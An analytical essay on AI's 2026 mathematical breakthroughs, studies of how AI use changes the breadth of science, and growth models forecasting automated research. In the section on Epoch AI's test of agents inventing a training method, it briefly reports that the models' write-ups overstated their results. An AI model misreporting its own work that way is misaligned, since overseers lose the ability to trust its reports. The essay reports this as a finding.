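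AI has found counterexamples through different kinds of search. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an expert who considers it "highly unlikely" that brute force found the Jacobian counterexample. Schneier writes in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that the model seems to have combined some learned intuition with extensive computation. Whatever the method, the main difficulty was finding one object among a huge number of candidates, and checking it was quick. The unit distance disproof is also a counterexample, but its main difficulty was recognizing that a construction from another field was worth pursuing.

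### Methods behind the later results

Since Gowers wrote in August, AI has proved several major general theorems, so the pattern he described no longer holds. The table groups the best-known results by the main source of each idea, where the evidence allows it.

| Result, 2026 | Kind of result | What is known of its discovery | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | Counterexample | A general-purpose model extended Erdős's grid to number fields of growing degree | Bridge between fields |
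| Jacobian conjecture, July | Counterexample | Learned intuition and extensive computation | Search for an example |
| Local smoothing, October | General theorem | OpenAI's models found a proof and put it into Lean the next day | Not yet clear |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | General theorem | A number theorist guided Claude, extending a method from a neighbouring area | Depth within a field |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, November | General theorem | A research system found a proof on the third day of a run | Not yet clear |
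| VP ≠ VNP, November | General theorem | Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof | Not yet clear |
| Linear programming, November | New algorithm | An OpenAI system found it | Not yet clear |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, November | Counterexample | An OpenAI system found it, and Lean accepted the proof | Not yet clear |

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below any limit has errors about as small as they could be. On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not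 to publish it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and had two independent kernels check the proof, with no errors.

In his announcement, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov used objects that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge found the right setting for an analogy and looked for a substitute, which turned out to be a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

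The proof draws on a wide range of work, nearly all of it from one discipline. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians had long hoped to carry ideas from the polynomial version of the hypothesis over to whole numbers. The new element was the ability to keep such a long argument correct. Human guidance also mattered more than in the unit distance case, since Alpöge had spent his student years preparing for this problem and worked with Claude for months. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but according to Anthropic, that attempt produced a smaller result by extending earlier mathematicians' ideas.

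This classification is provisional, because people are still working out how the proof works. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reported that, as of 22 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Three days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. The short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. The theorem is secure because Lean has checked it, but mathematicians may yet find that its decisive step came from somewhere unexpected.

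#### Results whose source is not yet clear

A Lean certificate shows that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies two other central conjectures of analysis. A theorem can have wide consequences within its field whether or not its proof uses ideas from other fields.

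VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. It states that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size. A proof must exclude every possible method, so a single example can't settle the question. The same is true of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, found a proof of the conjecture. In this case, human experts have already gone through the argument and understood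 it.

The two optimisation results are closer to what Gowers saw in August. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) describes an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under a set of linear limits. The number of steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other result disproves the conjecture that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. A system can search for an algorithm or a counterexample. But the unit distance disproof was also a counterexample, and finding it depended on connecting different fields, so the kind of result doesn't show how the system found it.

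### Successes and attempts

Famous successes are a biased sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results but did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems.

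In October, OpenAI posted a larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on about 9 percent of them, and fully solved fewer. If the August model had succeeded at the same rate, ten solutions would have taken about 108 attempts and cost up to $215,000. The August problems were probably harder than average, so the number of attempts may have been higher.

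None of these counts shows how many of the 372 results joined ideas from different fields. Schneier sorts recent AI mathematics as a whole into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques that experts "either did not know or did not think of using". The second group combines techniques that experts didn't know, which may well have come from distant fields, with techniques they knew but didn't think of using, which may have come from their own or nearby fields.

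Even if we classified every success, we would still need to compare the successes with the failures. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 problems needed an idea from a distant field.

| Type of problem | Attempted | Progress made | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an idea from a distant field | 400 | 80 | 20% | 22% |
| Needs only ideas from its own field | 3,600 | 292 | 8% | 78% |

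In these invented figures, the model succeeds about two and a half times as often on problems that require connecting distant fields as on problems within a single field. Connecting distant fields is therefore its comparative advantage, provided people don't show a similar difference. Yet more than three-quarters of its results come from within a single field, because most of the problems on the list are of that kind. With a different list, the same model could appear to advance mathematics mainly by connecting fields.

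## What happened to the range of science as researchers adopted AI

The choice of problems affects how much of AI's mathematics joins distant fields. Researchers in other sciences also choose which problems to use AI on, and publication databases record the results. Most of the long-run data concern prediction tools, such as programs that classify medical images or predict a protein's shape. Each is trained on one kind of data for one kind of task. Language models are trained on text from many fields and could suggest links between them, but they came into wide use only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If prediction tools narrowed the range of science, that would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of language models.

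### Narrower topics among papers that use AI

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. On papers labelled by experts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. The most common AI methods were mainly older pattern-recognition techniques.

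Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Part of this gap may arise because scientists who write more papers have more chances to be counted as AI users. If 1 percent of papers used AI at random, someone with 30 papers would have a 26 percent chance of having used it at least once, compared with 3 percent for someone with 3 papers. AI users would therefore be more prolific on average even if AI did not increase their output. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

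To measure the range of topics, they mapped papers so that those with similar content were close together. They sampled 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from it to the furthest paper. Across 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. This measure is crude because one outlying paper determines each distance, but the AI papers were also spread less evenly across topics. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) similarly reports that, in most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI.

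Hao and colleagues compared two groups of papers, not science before and after AI, though they write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied. An invented example shows how the two comparisons differ. Ten scientists each publish one paper a year, all on different topics. Six of them adopt an AI tool that works on only two topics, both of which have plenty of data and are among the six they already study. Each of these six scientists now publishes three papers a year.

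| Situation | Papers a year | Topics in AI papers | Topics in all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | None | 10 |
| Adopters write only about the two data-rich topics | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Adopters keep their old topics and add two AI papers each | 22 | 2 | 10 |

In the second row, every adopter gains, but the group loses four topics. No adopter has a reason to return to a neglected topic, because doing so would cut their output by two-thirds. In the third row, the group loses no topics. AI papers cover only two topics in both rows, so comparing them with other papers can't show whether the group has lost any.

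There is some evidence that AI draws research towards data-rich topics. Hao and colleagues found that topics with more available data attracted more AI research, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to how much it attracted. They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They take this as a sign of crowding, in which many groups work on the same popular problem without engaging with each other.

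The lower rate of mutual citation could also mean that people in separate fields are using the same tool. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) found that papers cited without any of the work around them tend to be reusable tools, datasets and reviews, and that they attract more citations from other fields. Hao and colleagues' data give some support to both explanations. Pairs of papers that cited the same work but not each other were usually further apart in topic than pairs that cited each other, though the closest of them were extremely close.

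### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

A prediction tool can also supply data where there was none. AlphaFold2, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its genetic sequence. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

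In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) used this release as a natural experiment. About 8 percent of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure, so the predictions added little to what researchers knew about them. The predictions added a lot for most of the others. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that only reported structures.

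They compared rates of growth because the proteins with known structures already had 9 to 18 times as many papers each. Suppose papers on those proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100, while papers on the other group rose from 100 to 132. Papers on the other group would have grown by a factor of 1.32, compared with 1.10 for the proteins with known structures, which is a relative increase of 20 percent. The actual relative increase was 16 to 25 percent over the whole period after the release, and 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

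This is better evidence of cause than comparing scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not. Research on the two groups of proteins had grown at similar rates before 2021, and papers on the newly predicted proteins were about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold by 2024. But the estimate is relative, so slower growth in research on the well-known proteins could account for some of it.

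Two other studies of the same release had similar findings. *Folding knowledge* reports that publication counts more than doubled for proteins with greater AlphaFold2 coverage, a much larger change, although this is an association rather than a proven effect. Sun, Choi and Yin's *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* also treats the release as a natural experiment and contrasts its results with the concern that AI narrows science.

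These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues if researchers go where the data are. A tool that needs a lot of data draws them to subjects that already have it, while AlphaFold created data for subjects that had little. The two studies also cover different papers. A biologist who looks up a predicted structure may not mention AI in the title or abstract, so the classifier would miss the paper, but Hill and Stein would count it. A study of only papers about AI methods could therefore leave out much of the broadening that AI makes possible.

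However, the broadening took place mostly within protein science. Moving from a famous protein to a neglected one is exploration, but it doesn't require ideas from a distant field. Hill and Stein also found no increase in published tests of potential drugs against the proteins with newly predicted structures, though the estimates were imprecise and companies keep much of this work private. They suggest that researchers may first need to learn what these proteins do in the body, which can't be learned from structure alone.

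### Combinations with computer science

In *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Chen, Ho and colleagues tested more directly whether AI-related papers are more likely to combine fields. They studied 93 million papers from 2000 to 2021 and counted a paper as AI-related if its abstract contained any of 25 common AI terms. Following Uzzi and colleagues, they scored each paper's novelty by its most unusual pairs of cited journals. In a typical field, the median AI paper scored 0.69 standard deviations higher than the median non-AI paper.

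The references gave less support to the idea that AI connects distant fields. AI papers had 53 percent more references to other fields but 102 percent more to their own. A paper that would otherwise have had 10 of each would have about 15 to other fields and 20 to its own, so the share to other fields would fall from 50 to 43 percent. Chen and colleagues found that the additional references to other fields were also concentrated in a few, mainly computer science, engineering and psychology.

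The higher novelty scores may therefore mostly reflect the adoption of AI itself. A geologist who uses a neural network will probably cite a computer science paper alongside geology papers, which can be scored as an unusual combination. This does connect two fields, but one of them is nearly always the field that supplied the AI. It doesn't mean that AI helped the geologist find a useful idea in a third field, such as immunology.

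Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, separated papers that applied an existing AI model from papers that adapted one to a new problem. In a sample of more than a million papers, applying an existing model had the strongest link with unusual combinations, while adapting one had a stronger link with new terms, which they used as a sign of new concepts. The same objection applies to the combinations. Neither study can show that AI caused the novelty, since scientists with unusual projects may be more likely to try AI. Both studies mostly cover work done before language models were common in research. Ding and colleagues measure long-run impact by citations over ten years, and no paper written with ChatGPT is that old yet.

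### What users of language models read and cite

Studies of researchers' use of language models usually identify users from their prose. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written abstracts with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, and used the differences in wording to detect AI assistance in preprints up to June 2024. After their first flagged preprint, researchers posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints, depending on the archive, than similar researchers with no flagged preprints. They were also 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited.

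In a second test, Kusumegi and colleagues studied what happened after Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to Bing in February 2023. They compared the documents that people reached on the preprint server arXiv through Bing and Google, before and after the change. Visits to books through Bing rose by 26.3 percent relative to Google, and Bing users also reached newer and less-cited work. This is stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of authors, because the timing of the launch didn't depend on any individual scientist. Still, the chatbot may have attracted new users to Bing who already had broader interests.

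These results are evidence against the fear that language models direct everyone to the same famous papers. However, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that references recommended by language models resemble human choices but lean further towards high-impact work. Authors may be correcting for this when they decide what to cite, or the search tools may behave differently from a model answering from memory.

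A newer or less famous paper can still come from a nearby field, so none of this shows that users draw on more distant fields. Fang and Evans came closer to measuring that. After authors started using language models, their references shifted towards the reusable kind of work that other fields also cite. The shift was between 0.05 and 0.12 standard deviations, about enough to move an average author from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 55th. Fang and Evans caution that they inferred adoption from text and that adopters may differ from other authors in many ways.

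Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, compared papers by the same authors in the same fields, using about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024. Papers with more AI-like text cited a broader mix of fields, but this link weakened by almost two-thirds over that period. They suggest that language models may help authors combine sources close to their own subject.

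But the link was strongest before ChatGPT existed, so language models can't explain most of it. The detector may have picked up a formal style that was already common in broad papers. Once many authors used language models for ordinary papers too, its score would have become a weaker sign of breadth, even if nobody had changed what they read. Yan and Ni also found that papers with more AI-like text became more disruptive after 2022, but they followed citations for at most two years. They caution that the disruption score measures patterns of citation, not the long-run importance of ideas.

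Longer and more varied reference lists may also contain more padding. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers cited more references on a wider range of topics, but warns that some may have little to do with the argument. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that manuscripts with higher estimated AI use had more references to works that don't exist. Citation databases can't match these references to a field, so the references probably don't inflate measures of breadth much. But they suggest that some authors didn't read everything they cited, and unread sources can't have contributed ideas to a paper.

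### Broader careers, but not a broader literature

The clearest sign of wider exploration comes from where scientists publish. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the recent work of 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists with the trend before 2023.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 compared with earlier trend |
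|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of fields in which a scientist published | 2.3 | 2.8 | 15.6% higher |
| Share of scientists publishing in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% | 23.2% higher |
| Index of breadth that gives more weight to distant fields | 0.176 | 0.199 | 13.0% higher |

More scientists combined biomedical work with engineering, and fewer stayed within neighbouring biomedical fields. This is closer to cross-field work than anything in the AlphaFold data, but the timing alone doesn't show that language models were responsible. Scientists whose papers contained a lot of AI-like text had already worked in more fields before 2023. The gap then widened, even when Zheng and colleagues compared scientists matched by field, career stage, country group and number of papers. They conclude that scientists who worked in many fields were more likely to adopt AI, and that adopting it may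 have reinforced the habit.

AI may also have partly filled the role of a colleague from another field. Among scientists who used AI heavily for writing, the breadth of their own work depended less on the breadth of their collaborators' expertise. If language models caused this, they would be easing the burden of knowledge as economists hoped, by letting one person do work that used to need a team. But a detector of AI prose can only identify who used a model to write, not who used it to find an idea or learn a method. In a survey that Zheng and colleagues cite, scientists who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to use it for other research tasks, so AI writing is an imperfect sign of those other uses.

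The literature as a whole has changed much less. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured topic diversity by how much vocabulary pairs of papers shared, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022, as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning, and has slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent sharp fall in the health and life sciences after 2022 mostly disappeared when they removed 105 standard phrases, such as those in licensing notices and lists of authors' contributions. The measure could miss a modest change because two randomly chosen papers share so little vocabulary, and data ending in 2025 are too early to show the effect of agents that do research largely on their own.

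Scientists can each work in more fields without changing the overall mix of papers. Suppose a biologist and an engineer each write two papers a year in their own field. If both switch to writing one paper in each field, each has doubled their range, but together they still produce two biology papers and two engineering papers. Whether science has gained anything depends on what each brings to the other's field, which a count of fields per scientist doesn't measure.

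## What this means for forecasts of automated research

Forecasters of automated research have to estimate how fast AI will produce results and how long it can keep up that pace. Both depend on where the results come from. If AI research agents mostly join existing ideas from separate fields, their output could rise quickly while they work through the connections that people missed. After that, their output would depend on how many new connections appear. If agents mostly reason and test their way to results within a field, the supply of missed connections matters much less.

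### Whether unmade connections run out

Let B be the number of useful connections between fields that nobody has made but that agents could find and test today. Each year agents use up a fraction k of this stock, which gives kB results. Each result also opens r new connections on average, as the unit distance disproof did when it led mathematicians to a counterexample to the sum-product conjecture. The stock therefore changes at the rate

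−kB + rkB = −k(1 − r)B

If r is below 1, the stock shrinks towards zero. The total number of results it ever yields is

B + rB + r²B + … = B/(1 − r)

The table takes B as 1,000 and k as 20 percent a year.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Results in the first year | 190 | 198 |
| Results in the first ten years | 1,264 | 1,813 |
| Results per year after 20 years | 27 | 134 |
| Total results | 2,000 | 10,000 |

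The totals differ by a factor of five, but the first year's results differ by only 4 percent. A forecaster who has seen one or two good years can't tell which case applies.

Faster agents raise k, which brings results forward without adding to the total. If agents worked ten times as fast and r was 0.5, they would produce 1,264 results in the first year, 465 in the second and 171 in the third, so a forecast extrapolated from the first year would be far too high. Better models could enlarge B by finding connections that older models missed, so a series of new models could keep output high for years even if r was low.

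If ordinary research within fields also supplies material for n new connections a year, the yearly output of connections eventually settles at n/(1 − r), however fast the agents are. With n at 20, that is 40 a year when r is 0.5 and 200 when r is 0.9. In the long run, an AI that could only connect fields would therefore multiply the output of within-field research but could not replace it unless r reached 1, at which point connecting could sustain itself.

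Nobody has measured r. Branwen points out that adding an item to a collection of N items creates N new pairs, which suggests that r grows with the collection. If one pair in a million is useful, a new result opens about 0.018 useful connections in a collection the size of Wang and Luan's 17,650 papers, and 0.9 in a collection of 900,000. Beyond a million papers, r would pass 1, and testing would become the limit, as in Weitzman's model. But the share of useful pairs probably falls as a collection grows, because later papers increasingly repeat what earlier ones contain.

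The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, distinguishes "fishing out", where each advance makes the next one harder, from progress that opens up further possibilities. He cites evidence from economic growth and computer chips that a sudden jump in AI's abilities would raise growth more at first than later. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort adds only a quarter as much. These estimates for research as a whole come from human research, which leaves most distant combinations unexamined, so they may be too pessimistic about agents that can examine them.

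### Steps that stay slow

A proposed connection becomes a result only after a proof checker, an experiment or an expert has verified it. Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks in which the slow ones hold back the rest, and a parameter θ sets how strongly they do so. At θ = 1, progress is the ordinary average of output across the tasks, so high output on one makes up for low output on another. At θ = −1, progress is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. For two tasks with outputs of 1 and 1,000, the ordinary average is about 500 and the harmonic mean is just under 2.

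Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending, and people account for the rest. If every task in that third became infinitely productive and θ was −1, research would progress only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of what slows research down would make it 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks would multiply that by another 1.5. If AI could do only half of the tasks in that third, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

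The same calculation applies to connecting fields. If a task takes up a share s of the research budget, making it free and perfect speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². If a laboratory spends 5 percent of its budget looking for ideas in other fields, making that search free and perfect would speed up its progress by about 11 percent.

In this model, the number of tasks that AI takes over matters more than how well it does any one of them. Even with infinitely productive machines, taking over a quarter of human research tasks would speed up progress at most fourfold, while taking over 90 percent could speed it up 225-fold. A tenfold gain would require AI to do slightly more than half of the tasks. Agrawal and colleagues quote Amodei's 2024 prediction that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which is also a tenfold gain. On Benjamin Jones's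 assumptions, an AI that was brilliant at linking papers but did little else could not produce that gain.

The value of θ is open to dispute. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of fields that put it at about −1 in the median field, but that study compared the contributions of people in teams, not of people and machines. As further evidence, he notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

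A more basic objection is that the model treats every task as essential. A drug project can't skip its safety tests, but scientists can skip the search for ideas in distant fields, and most do. They may spend little on it because they find it hard, so how little they spend may be a poor measure of what the search would be worth if it were easy. The estimated 11 percent gain could therefore be far too low if AI makes possible projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

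### Which fields would move first

Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that an AI can go from question to tested software thousands of times without running a physical experiment. Drugs and new chips, however, need physical tests.

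If AI agents advance science mainly by connecting distant fields, biomedicine should be among the first to benefit, because its literature is huge and scattered and so should contain many unmade connections. This is roughly why Amodei thought in 2023 that it was the most promising field. But Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that generating hypotheses from published findings is seldom the slowest step in biomedical research. Just getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months.

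So far, AI's clearest successes have come in mathematics, as the bottleneck models predict. AI could still advance science mainly by connecting distant fields, since biology may have more connections that take a long time to test. Forecasts should therefore give separate dates for when AI proposes a connection and when someone confirms it. Connections that apply a computational method from one field to another, as Schwartz's did from particle physics to evolutionary trees, should be confirmed years before those that need a clinical trial.

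Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed the same since 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Most growth came from moving more tasks to machines, because however much machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks left to people soon limit growth. They then project two futures in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research.

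| | Machines improve as in business generally | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The infinite income shows how strongly the result depends on the speed of automation, though it also means the model no longer describes a real economy. In the slower case, whether machines eventually take over every task makes almost no visible difference for 75 years. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT when each of a long list of tasks had become automatic, so their projections are only as reliable as its answers. Halving its estimates reduces the gap between the annual improvement rates of machines and people from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

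Choosing what to study may be one of the last slow steps in research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If that choice remains slow, an agent that produces thousands of possible connections makes it harder by giving people more options to assess.

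### When fields speed each other up

Bottlenecks slow research down, but progress in one field can speed up another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. New ideas get harder to find in their model, but two feedback loops counteract this. Advances in technology help researchers make further advances, and a richer economy pays for more research. If the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

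An invented example with two sectors, chips and software, shows why the links between sectors matter. In it, a 1 percent improvement in either sector leads to a further 0.7 percent improvement in that sector and a 0.4 percent improvement in the other. Without the links, each sector's progress would fade, because improvements of 1 percent, 0.7 percent, 0.49 percent and so on add up to only about 3.3 percent. With the links, each round of improvement is 1.1 times as large as the last, so progress accelerates. If the links were half as strong, each round would be 0.9 times as large as the last, and progress would fade again. As in the model of unmade connections, whether progress accelerates or fades depends on whether one advance leads to more or less than one other.

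In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Even in their fast case, Jones and Tonetti don't project infinite income until around 2060. The results probably differ largely because Davidson and colleagues assume that AI already does all software research, while Jones and Tonetti let machines take over tasks gradually.

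One field in such a network can help another without anyone combining their ideas. Faster chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments. But if AI made it easier to use one field's ideas in another, the links would become stronger, and near the threshold a small change could turn fading growth into explosive growth. This is the strongest reason for a forecaster to care about the thesis. Researchers could look for stronger links in patents. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2023) built a global innovation network to study how one sector's past inventions benefit later inventions in others. A similar network for the years since 2023 might show whether the links between distant sectors have grown stronger.

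In the simulation, explosive growth still starts when software research is fully automated. An AI that was mainly good at connecting fields would not meet that condition, because people would still have to design the experiments, interpret failures and decide what to try next.

### AI research as a test case

AI research is a good place to look for these abilities, since its experiments run on computers and the models were trained on its literature. By one measure, agents have improved very quickly. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation METR of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by May 2026. But the estimates come from a fixed set of tasks, so they don't measure how well an agent chooses what to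 work on.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that described it, and they ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

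A lack of knowledge from other fields probably doesn't explain why the earlier models fell short. The human method, as its name suggests, combines self-distillation with policy optimisation, two machine learning techniques that were surely covered in the models' training data. Two newer models already had information about the method itself, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task. So even when a model had the idea, it had trouble making it work. The earlier models probably lacked research taste as well, since they had to choose which ideas deserved their computing budget and then misjudged how well those ideas had done. This is only one method, though, and another might depend more on ideas from outside machine learning.

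In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this outcome with the agents' progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

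The agents in this study were given the question, so a poor choice of topic can't explain their failure. They still had to choose an approach and interpret the results. The graders had already answered the same questions themselves and may have been hard on answers that differed from their own. Two papers are also too few to support a general success rate. But the pattern matches what Gowers described in mathematics, where models were good at carrying out an approach but poor at deciding when to abandon it.

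A larger test in November 2026 gave a similar result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine learning research problems. The models had 12 hours and powerful chips, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

These tests suggest that better judgement and execution would help current agents more than wider reading. They don't show that connections between fields are worthless for AI research, because none of them gave agents a particular reason to look outside machine learning. An agent that borrowed a better method from physics could have scored well in Owen and Bye's test, but nothing suggests that any did.

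### What the companies report

Companies that use AI in their own research give mixed accounts of its effect. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

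The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements may not conflict. If AI research gets harder over time, progress would have slowed without AI's help, so a steady rate could mean that AI offset the slowdown. Kavukcuoglu may also have been counting any useful help from AI, while the report looked for a change in the overall rate. Neither statement shows whether the help came from connecting fields, and the report's figures on code suggest that much of it was programming.

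According to The Decoder, Anthropic goes further, saying that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That percentage is a poor measure of the decisions' importance. If people make 5 decisions in 100, those 5 may determine where most of the computing budget goes. Anthropic's claim also excludes the major shifts themselves, and the company has a commercial interest in its model looking capable.

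The forecasting company FutureSearch doesn't expect full automation of AI research at Google DeepMind soon. It estimates about a 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research by the end of 2027. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists these thresholds as not reached.

### What expert timelines and growth models leave out

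In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. People inside AI companies expect some milestones much sooner. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91 percent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults.

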